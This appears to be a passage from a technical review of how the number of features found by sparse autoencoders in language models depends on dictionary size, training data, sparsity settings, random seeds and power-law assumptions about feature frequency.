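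One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The difference was half as big for the larger autoencoder, which supports the view that the smaller dictionary was missing something.

The exact figure of 657 deserves less weight because it depends on the threshold. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 small after exploring how added latents affected the error, and chose 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B after the same kind of analysis. A novel latent may also be a combination of features, or one part of a manifold, that the smaller dictionary described badly.

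One way to test whether latents in large dictionaries break down into simpler parts is to train a second autoencoder on the latents' directions instead of on activations. One such "meta-SAE", trained on the 49,152 latent directions of one dictionary, had 2,304 units, with about four active for each latent, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Many of the units closely resembled latents in a dictionary of 3,072 latents trained on the language model's activations.

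Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger dictionaries are often compositions of simpler ones. However, the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that variance could be specific to individual latents. Absorption could also explain the Einstein example. If the model has an Einstein feature that always occurs with "scientist" and "famous person", its latent could absorb part of those directions and still correspond to a real feature that should be counted.

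They also conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. That advice doesn't help with counting, because the number of features is what the researcher is trying to find out.

### Dividing latents among features

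Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how the number of features found should grow with dictionary size. They treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If feature i is present on a share p_i of inputs and receives n_i latents, the autoencoder minimises

p_1 · L(n_1) + p_2 · L(n_2) + …

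where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents, including the sparsity penalty, and the n_i add up to the dictionary size M. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Its creators acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present at strength 1. A feature with no latent adds a loss of 1 whenever it is present. One latent reduces this loss to the sparsity penalty λ, and a second does not lower it further. With M latents, the total loss is therefore lowest when each of the M most common features has one latent, so the number of features found is M, as long as the subject model has that many.

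A feature with several dimensions can use more latents. On a circle, for example, each latent can cover an arc, and more latents allow narrower arcs and a lower total loss. This is tiling. Suppose that the loss on one such feature falls as n^(−b), and that feature frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+a)). The mathematics is then the same as in Brill's model of networks that divide their capacity among manifolds, with latents in place of parameters. If b is larger than a, the number of features found is still proportional to M. If b is smaller than a, it grows only as

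M^((1+b)/(1+a))

because it pays to keep refining the common features instead of starting on rarer ones.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or 0.73. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents then finds about 29 times as many features. The full calculation gives roughly 10,000 features for 1 million latents and 300,000 for 100 million. In both cases, the most common feature alone takes up about 30% of the latents. The autoencoder's loss still falls as a power law, M^(−b), so a smooth improvement in reconstruction doesn't show that a larger dictionary is finding new features.

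A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated a case with a = 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was discrete. When b was much smaller than a, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

### Whether real autoencoders waste latents on tiling

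How seriously to take this depends on the shapes of features in real networks. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on artificial shapes and measured how the loss fell as they added latents. An autoencoder could use dozens of latents on a circle before the loss levelled off, and at least 10,000 on hollow spheres with more dimensions. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, b was roughly 0.05.

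All points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from the centre, so a feature would always be present at the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions. This is probably because the autoencoder uses two latents per axis, one for each direction, and combines them to rebuild any point. An eight-dimensional feature would then take about 16 latents, which inflates the count but doesn't use up the dictionary.

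They consider varying strength more realistic and regard this result as probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice, but they leave the question open because they don't know a or the shapes of real features. One of their more speculative suggestions is to take a from the loss exponents of language models, which would put it between 0.07 and 0.34. With b = 0.05, the dictionary that is 100 times larger would find 92 times as many features if a is 0.07, and 37 times as many if a is 0.34. So even if real autoencoders are in the bad regime, the distortion could be anywhere from slight to severe.

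Tiling should also be visible in the dictionary, since latents that share a small manifold should have very similar directions. In several dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, few latents had a near-duplicate. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that the researchers examined more closely, these neighbours were dead. An autoencoder trained on an image model, Inception-v1, had a meaningful share of very similar latents, though these could be duplicates rather than evidence of tiling.

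This check works better for manifolds with few dimensions. Ten thousand directions scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.94, so a search for pairs with a cosine above 0.97 would miss most of them. Higher-dimensional manifolds like this one also used the most latents in the artificial tests.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found direct evidence of some tiling among latents for years and days of the week. Individual latents responded to limited regions of each manifold, and several of them together covered it. One feature can therefore take up several latents in practice, but for counting features, it matters more whether the number of latents per feature keeps rising as the dictionary grows.

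### Choosing dictionary sizes for two models

To compare subject models of different sizes, a researcher has to choose a dictionary size for each, and the obvious ways of choosing it predetermine how the feature count changes with model size. The following table again uses Liu and colleagues' estimate that a model with ten times the parameters is 2.5 times as wide, and assumes that nearly all latents are active on some tokens.

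| How the researcher sets dictionary size | Latents after tenfold growth in parameters | Theory that predicts this number |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every model | The same number | Strong superposition |
| A fixed multiple of the model's width | 2.5 times as many | Weak superposition |
| In proportion to the model's parameters | 10 times as many | Quantization model |

A researcher who counted latents could therefore "confirm" any of the three theories by choosing the matching rule.

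Removing splits and duplicates from the count wouldn't fully solve this. Suppose a small model has 1 million discrete features and a large one has the same million plus 9 million rarer ones. If both dictionaries have 100,000 latents, the allocation model predicts that each will find the same 100,000 common features. The two counts would be equal, even though the large model has ten times as many features.

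Setting the dictionary size to a fixed multiple of the model's width can produce the opposite error, where the feature count grows only because the dictionary does. If two models have the same features but one is 2.5 times as wide, the wider model's dictionary will also be 2.5 times as large. With discrete features, the larger dictionary will find 2.5 times as many, until there are no more to find. With the manifolds in the worked example, it will find about twice as many.

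Percentages also depend on dictionary size. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested what share of latents had a recognisable role in a model's computation. The share was lower in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, and one possible explanation the paper considers is a larger dictionary, which lowers the percentage even if the number of specialised features is similar. For example, 5,000 such features would be 31% of a dictionary of 16,000 but only 8% of one of 64,000. Splitting could lower the share further, because each narrow latent carries only part of the original feature's effect and may fall below the test's threshold.

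### A count that levels off

One way to avoid these problems would be to enlarge each model's dictionary until the count stopped rising. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, in parameter decomposition, the number of subcomponents in use barely changed when they made more available. If a sparse autoencoder behaved the same way, the count at which it levelled off might be a fair estimate of the number of features.

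*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. It considers inputs that each combine a few directions from a fixed set. If the combinations are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the inputs as briefly. The paper predicts that features found by small autoencoders will persist in larger ones. The "make sure" latent is compatible with this prediction, since a larger dictionary can add features while keeping the old ones. The base64 split is harder to reconcile with it. The uniqueness result also takes as given the size of the true dictionary, which a researcher counting features is trying to discover.

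Dorrell's analysis gives a more pessimistic answer for the standard training objective. Rebuilding an activation vector with a single latent that points along it gives the lowest loss, so if the number of latents is unlimited, the best solution is to keep splitting them until every distinct direction in the data has its own. The count would eventually level off, but at a number that depends on the sample of text and may have little to do with the model's features.

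Trained autoencoders may not come close to that optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only when others did. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged features as the theoretical optimum would. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latent that best matched a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it. A feature count could therefore level off because training reached a poor solution, even if reconstruction error was very low.

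The autoencoders that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 small show no clear limit on the number of features found. The last column below is the number of active latents divided by the dictionary size.

| Dictionary size | Reconstruction error | Latents active on an average token | Average use frequency of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 | 4.6% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 | 1.4% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 | 0.36% |
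| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 | 0.09% |

Each fourfold increase in dictionary size lowers the error by less than the one before, but the error is still falling at the largest size tested, 98,304, where it is 1.14. Novel latents also appeared at every doubling from 768 to 12,288. The number of active latents barely changes after the first step, so latents in a larger dictionary are active less often on average. New features, splits and tiles could all produce this pattern.

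Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that in small networks trained on multitask sparse parity, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when the penalty was weak. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length depends on the ruler, and recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. This makes comparisons more consistent, but leaves open whether "identical" should mean the same dictionary size or the same multiple of network width.

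Their count also gives rare features very little weight. They compute each latent's share of the total activation, take the entropy of these shares and raise e to that power, which gives an effective number of features. Four latents with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Splitting still affects the count. If one of the four equal latents splits into two equal halves, the count rises from 4 to about 4.8.

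When feature frequencies follow a power law, this effective number can level off even as the number of features grows without limit. Suppose every feature is equally strong when present and the frequencies have a slope of 1.35, as the quantization model predicts from the refitted Chinchilla exponent. Infinitely many such features would have an effective number of only about 81. A network with a million features and one with ten million would therefore have almost the same effective number, even though the theory attributes the fall in loss to the difference in their number of features.

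The number of features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model does not seem to have levelled off as dictionaries grew, at least not in a way that researchers could confidently interpret as the model's total. The closest case may be Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, where so many latents were dead that the number of live ones fell well short of the dictionary size. The subject model might have been running out of features common enough to find, or training might have failed to use the extra latents.

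## How training and chance change the number of features found

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text the researcher checks. If a latent activates on a fraction f of tokens, the chance that it stays inactive for T tokens is about e^(−fT).

Researchers use very different rules to decide when a latent is dead. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate over ten million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) calls one dead after more than 20 training batches without activity, or about 164,000 tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) requires a live latent to activate at least once per million tokens. The table applies these rules to latents with three true activation frequencies.

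| True use frequency | Chance of counting as dead after 164,000 tokens | After 10 million tokens | With a minimum of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 19% | Almost zero | Alive |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 37% | Dead |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 90% | Dead |

Gerasimov and colleagues use the 164,000-token window during training to identify dead latents, and then apply an auxiliary loss to them, following Gao and colleagues. They subtract the reconstruction from the activation vector and train the most strongly responding dead latents to reconstruct the remainder. This moves unused latents towards parts of the activation vector that the other latents reconstruct badly. The auxiliary loss can raise the number of live latents without any change in the subject model, so live counts from autoencoders trained with and without it are not comparable.

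A latent can also be alive without having learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained some autoencoders with decoder directions frozen at random values and others with encoder weights frozen the same way. Only 0.5% of latents were dead with frozen decoders and 1% with frozen encoders, compared with 0.1% in ordinary autoencoders.

### Features too rare for the training data

Suppose a feature is present on one token in a billion. It would appear 0.5 times on average in 500 million tokens, and an autoencoder trained on that many would have a 61% chance of getting no examples of it. In the 8 billion tokens that Bricken and colleagues used to train their autoencoder, the feature would appear about eight times. The language model they studied had been trained on 100 billion tokens, in which it would appear about 100 times. A language model can therefore be trained on many more examples of a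 rare feature than the autoencoder that is meant to find it.

Eight examples are unlikely to be enough for training to produce a latent for this feature anyway. The latent would improve the reconstruction of only eight tokens out of 8 billion, so using it for a more common feature would nearly always improve reconstruction more.

The token budget can limit the number of features found, just as dictionary size can. By Hutter's argument about memorising rare items, D tokens contain roughly the D^(1/s) most common features if feature frequencies follow a power law with slope s. With a slope of 1.35, ten times as many tokens contain about 5.5 times as many features.

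Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of a dictionary changes with more data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as having a counterpart if both pairings gave it the same partner, and a close match if both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7.

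The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK modifies the method that keeps the k largest latents by applying the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: close match | ReLU: close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the 500-million-token result, although most latents still had no close match. When the match isn't close, the two paired latents can respond to unrelated text. In one such pair, the 5-million-token latent responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

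Even the rates of close matches may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights, which would make their latents more similar than those of independent runs. The match rate was also still rising at 50 million tokens, so the comparison is not evidence that 500 million is enough.

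### Too few or too many active latents

The experimenter also sets how many latents can be active on each token, either directly or through the sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the correct setting is the number of features present in an average input. Researchers have often treated the setting as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one.

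Their smallest example has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. An autoencoder that was allowed an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly. The researchers then started an autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents gained a negative component instead.

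A larger example had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents learned all 50. With 5 active latents, every latent was a mixture of features, while with 18, many were still correct. Counting the latents does not show whether they are mixtures, since a dictionary of mixtures can be just as large as a correct one.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. With 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the right features had an error of 4.88, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the number of active latents is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

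They suggest choosing the number of active latents at which the latents' directions overlap least, because mixtures that share a component point in similar directions. In the toy example, this method gave the correct number, 11. In Gemma-2-2B, it agreed with the number at which single concepts were easiest to detect from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

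Comparing a small and a large subject model using autoencoders with the same number of active latents assumes that both models have the same number of features present on an average token. If the larger model has more, its autoencoder will mix features more, and the researcher may find fewer recognisable features in the larger model even though it has more.

### Counting 3,200 known features

The right sparsity setting may not be enough when features overlap. The features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main examples were all perpendicular, whereas Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present on each input. Their dictionaries had 3,200 latents, of which 20 were active on average, so both size and sparsity matched the data.

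When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that kept exactly the 20 largest latents on each input (the TopK method) recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. Three other kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3, although its rule differed from TopK's only in averaging the limit over a batch.

Korznikov and colleagues then gave the features different frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four autoencoders had the same dictionary size and explained 71% of the variance in the data, but TopK recovered 43% of the features (about 1,380) and the other three only 7% to 9% (between 220 and 290). The missing features were mostly rare. The rarer half of the features makes up only about 0.7% of all feature occurrences in this dataset, so an autoencoder could miss that half with almost no effect on its reconstruction.

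The test may be harder than finding features in a real language model because random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. They typically overlap by about 0.10 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The compressed-sensing bound in Katta's argument would require about 100 dimensions, times an unknown constant, for this many features, so the data are near the limit of what any method could read. But the features occurred independently, which made the test easier. Real features are correlated, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's small example, an autoencoder with slightly too few active latents mixed correlated features together.

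### What changes with the random seed

Autoencoder training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different solutions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents had a close match in the other autoencoder, by the test that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

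They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no close match in any of the other eight. In total, about 103,000 latents appeared in only one run, more than three times the number in a single dictionary. Many of them had clear interpretations, so they were not obviously noise. A researcher who pooled the runs could therefore count many more features for the same model and dictionary size.

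Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. The next table shows how these shares depend on the type of autoencoder and the number of active latents. (JumpReLU is a variant in which each latent learns its own threshold for activating.)

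| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Counting only stable latents would give about 13,300 features with the first autoencoder and 8,200 with the last. More training reduces the share of unstable latents, but not to zero. In the main TopK setting, that share levelled off at about 8% as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

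Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents concentrate in a part of the activation space that is similar from run to run, even though their individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders consistently found the other 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. If real unstable latents arise in this way, pooling latents across runs would count the same region many times.

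Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more stable. Archetypal SAE (Fel and colleagues, 2025) anchors the latents' directions to typical points in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and was much more stable.

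But stability alone cannot show that a dictionary is correct. A method that always returned the same fixed list of directions would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the model. The table shows that TopK dictionaries become more stable with fewer active latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents corrupt the dictionary, so the autoencoders might be making the same mistakes in every run.

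### Latents from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a baseline for any count meant to measure learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with randomised weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.

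They then used another language model to describe each sampled latent and to predict from that description where the latent would be active. In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a fresh random vector for each token, and the interpretability scores fell to near chance. The latents therefore seem to depend on consistent inputs, but not necessarily on trained weights.

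One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = D · z, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives W · x = (W · D) · z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features at the same strengths. Heap and colleagues found in toy networks that a nonlinearity can also preserve this structure or make it clearer. They left open whether this happens in language models.

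An untrained model cannot predict text, so whatever its latents represent has not lowered its loss. Interpretability scores also rose with size in the untrained models, and the dictionaries grew with model width. The number of latents above some score could therefore rise with model size even if no network has learned anything. Subtracting the untrained count might not correct for this, because the gap between trained and untrained scores was wider in the small models than in the large ones.

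Other measures do distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. Stability across seeds also distinguishes the two, at least for GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed when they randomised the weights. Counting only stable latents would therefore avoid attributing thousands of learned features to an untrained network. It would also favour common features, because stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

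Korznikov and colleagues instead used a baseline with a trained language model and a partly random autoencoder. In the least restrictive version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With JumpReLU, this autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one. With BatchTopK, its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the unrestricted one.

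That restriction still leaves substantial room for learning. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, so each latent can move a long way towards a real feature. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58%. The results show that good scores on ordinary metrics don't prove that a dictionary has found the right directions, but they don't show that autoencoders learn nothing from the model.

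### The part that autoencoders do not explain

In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the autoencoders left between 10% and 17% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained. This is large compared with the share that scaling theories attribute to rare features. Suppose that frequencies have a slope of 1.35, all features are equally strong, and each contributes to the variance in proportion to its frequency. The features beyond about the 420th most common would then together account for 10% of the variance, and increasing the number of features found from 100,000 to 1 million would explain only another 0.8%.

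The unexplained part may include features whose strengths the autoencoder gets slightly wrong, curved structures that a few straight directions describe badly, and activity with no sparse structure, as well as missing features. In Heap and colleagues' random-vector control, autoencoders often explained far less of the variance than in the other networks, which suggests that activity with no sparse structure is hard for them to rebuild. Because explained variance alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, a researcher cannot convert the missing 10% into a number of missing features.

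### What a usable count must report

For others to compare a feature count between subject models, it would need to come with at least:

- the dictionary size for each model and the rule that determined it;
- the number of live latents, the sample and cut-off used to define "dead", and any auxiliary loss;
- the number of training tokens, with a second count from a smaller budget to show whether the number is still rising;
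- the number of active latents per token and the reason for choosing it for each model;
- the number of seeds, the matching rule and its threshold, and how many latents recur;
- the same count for an untrained network of the same shape;
- the share of variance left unexplained in each model.

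## Whether feature frequencies follow the power law the theories need

A dictionary might show how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank, even without an agreed number of features. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, the quantization model needs a slope of 1.35 and weak superposition needs 1.88. Both theories need a slope above 1 whatever the exponent, because the frequencies on an endless list would otherwise add up to infinity. Gradient clustering gave a slope of 1.24 for skills, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Counting how often each autoencoder latent activates gives a separate estimate.

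### Concepts, latents and skills have different frequencies

"Frequency" can mean how often a concept appears in text, how often a latent activates (its firing frequency), or how often a skill lowers the loss. These can differ even for a single concept, such as Rwanda. Searching a text for the name gives the concept's frequency. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for Rwanda in their largest dictionary, and report that many such country latents also fire on descriptions of the country, so the latent may fire much more often than the name appears. Knowing about Rwanda lowers the loss only where it helps predict the next token, as after "The capital of Rwanda is". A model can predict many other tokens in an article about Rwanda from grammar alone.

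The quantization model concerns how often skills lower the loss, while weak superposition concerns how often a feature is present in the network. A latent's firing frequency does not measure how often a feature is present unless each latent matches one feature.

The frequency with which features fire and the frequency with which they help prediction can also follow power laws with different slopes. Suppose the firing frequency has a slope of 1.0, and the share of a feature's firings that help prediction falls as rank to the power −0.35. The frequency of helping then has a slope of 1.35, as the quantization model requires. Measuring the firing slope alone, whether it is 1.0 or 1.35, therefore can't show whether the model is right.

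### Which concepts get a latent

The best-known evidence on frequency comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and tested which concepts had a latent of their own. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the final token. Claude described each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. A description that said "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify, but one that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would not.

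They began with the chemical elements. Elements that appeared frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not. They then tested cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts per category, choosing names with few other meanings. They measured frequency by searching for each name with a space on either side, which overcounts elements like lead, whose names have other meanings.

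Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was similar across the four categories, and was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The live counts below are calculated from the dictionary sizes and the shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | Concept frequency at which a latent becomes likely |
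|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled concept frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries roughly followed a single S-shaped curve. They inferred that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. In a footnote, they speculated that Zipf's law may be the reason.

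If a dictionary's n live latents each represent a different one of the n most frequent concepts, its rarest concept has rank n and a frequency proportional to n^(−s). The largest dictionary has about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, so its rarest concept should be 11 times rarer if the slope s is 1. It should be 27 times rarer with the quantization model's slope of 1.35, and almost 100 times rarer with weak superposition's 1.88. A slope near 1 best fits the measured thresholds.

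But the latents do not represent one concept each. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. (Not every addition was a split: the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.)

Splitting could produce the same threshold from a very different slope. In the allocation model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, when the loss on each feature falls slowly enough with extra latents, a dictionary of size M finds a number of features proportional to M^((1+b)/(1+a)), where feature frequencies have slope 1 + a. The frequency of the rarest feature found is proportional to that number to the power −(1+a), or M^(−(1+b)), which doesn't depend on the feature slope. With b = 0.05, the value they measured on artificial shapes, an 11-fold increase in live latents makes the rarest feature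 found 13 times rarer, whether the true slope is 1.35 or 1.88. It would be hard to distinguish 11 from 13 with only three dictionaries and a threshold read from a gradual curve.

The test also used only one subject model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them, so the dictionary lacked rare concepts that the model knew. The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State could together specify New York City. The text used to train the autoencoders closely resembled the model's own training text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two determined the threshold. A theory of scaling needs the frequency below which the subject model itself fails to learn a concept, and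 finding it would require models of several sizes.

### How often latents fire

Later work has measured firing frequencies directly. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, measured them in autoencoders that Gao and colleagues released. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used three TopK dictionaries for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. In the table, R² is the share of variation in log frequency that the fitted curve accounts for.

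| Subject model and dictionary | Fitted slope | Range and quality of fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | About 1.0, after a shift in rank | R² of 0.982 overall, 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 to 65,000 latents | 1.00 to 1.20 | R² of 0.868 to 0.887, with a sharp drop at the rare end |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.74 | Ranks 100 to 10,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.57 | Ranks 100 to 10,000 |

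None of these slopes reaches 1.35, and the Gemma Scope ones are below 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath infer from theirs that a would be between about 0.5 and 0.7 if latents matched features one to one. But in their model, frequencies fall as rank to the power −(1+a), so slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 would give a = −0.43 and a = −0.26. A negative a cannot produce the power-law loss that the theory is meant to explain. They warn that absorption, composed latents and tiling could distort the relationship between latents and features, and slopes this low make some distortion more likely.

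Larger dictionaries had shallower slopes in both Gemma studies. It is less clear why one study found much steeper slopes than the other, because their autoencoders differ in architecture and amount of training data, and the studies fitted different parts of the curve. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the layer, so they don't show that early layers have steeper curves than later ones.

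### Why the line bends at both ends

A power law could not fit these curves all the way to the most common latent. No latent can be active on more than 100% of tokens, so the top of the curve has to flatten. Peter and Søgaard's smallest dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on each token. If the firing frequencies were exactly proportional to 1/rank and added up to 64, the most common latent would have to be active on over 600% of tokens, and the first six latents would all be above 100%. In their largest dictionary, which has 256 active latents per token, the first 21 would be above 100%.

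Ayonrinde's formula allows for this by adding a constant to the rank:

frequency proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8)^1.0

With this shift, the most common latent fires only about twice as often as the tenth, whereas a plain 1/rank law would make it fire ten times as often. The shift has little effect by rank 100. Ayonrinde reports that similar values worked for different dictionary sizes.

The rare end matters more for scaling theories, and the fits are worst there. Ayonrinde found that latents beyond about rank 20,000 fire less often than the formula predicts. Peter and Søgaard also found a sharp drop, but they measured frequencies on only 100,000 tokens, so they could have missed latents that fire less often than once in that many tokens. The small sample probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because even with a slope of 1.20, a power law predicts that the last latent in the dictionary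 would fire about ten times in that sample.

Ayonrinde suggests that the autoencoder's training causes the steep drop at the rare end. A latent that fires rarely receives few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less and may eventually die. If that's right, the drop reflects how autoencoders learn and reveals little about how often rare features occur. Excluding the rare end from the fit would be reasonable, but the fitted slope would then describe only the more common features.

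### A stricter test for power laws

Every rank-frequency curve slopes downwards, because someone has sorted it. Fitting a straight line to a sorted list usually gives a high R², whatever distribution the numbers came from. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, proposed a stricter procedure, which for latents would work like this:

1. For each possible lower cut-off, fit a power law to the frequencies above it. Keep the cut-off that gives the smallest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions.
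2. Estimate the slope by maximum likelihood instead of drawing a line through the plot.
3. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and repeat the whole fit on each. If no more than a tenth of them fit as badly as the real data, reject the power law.
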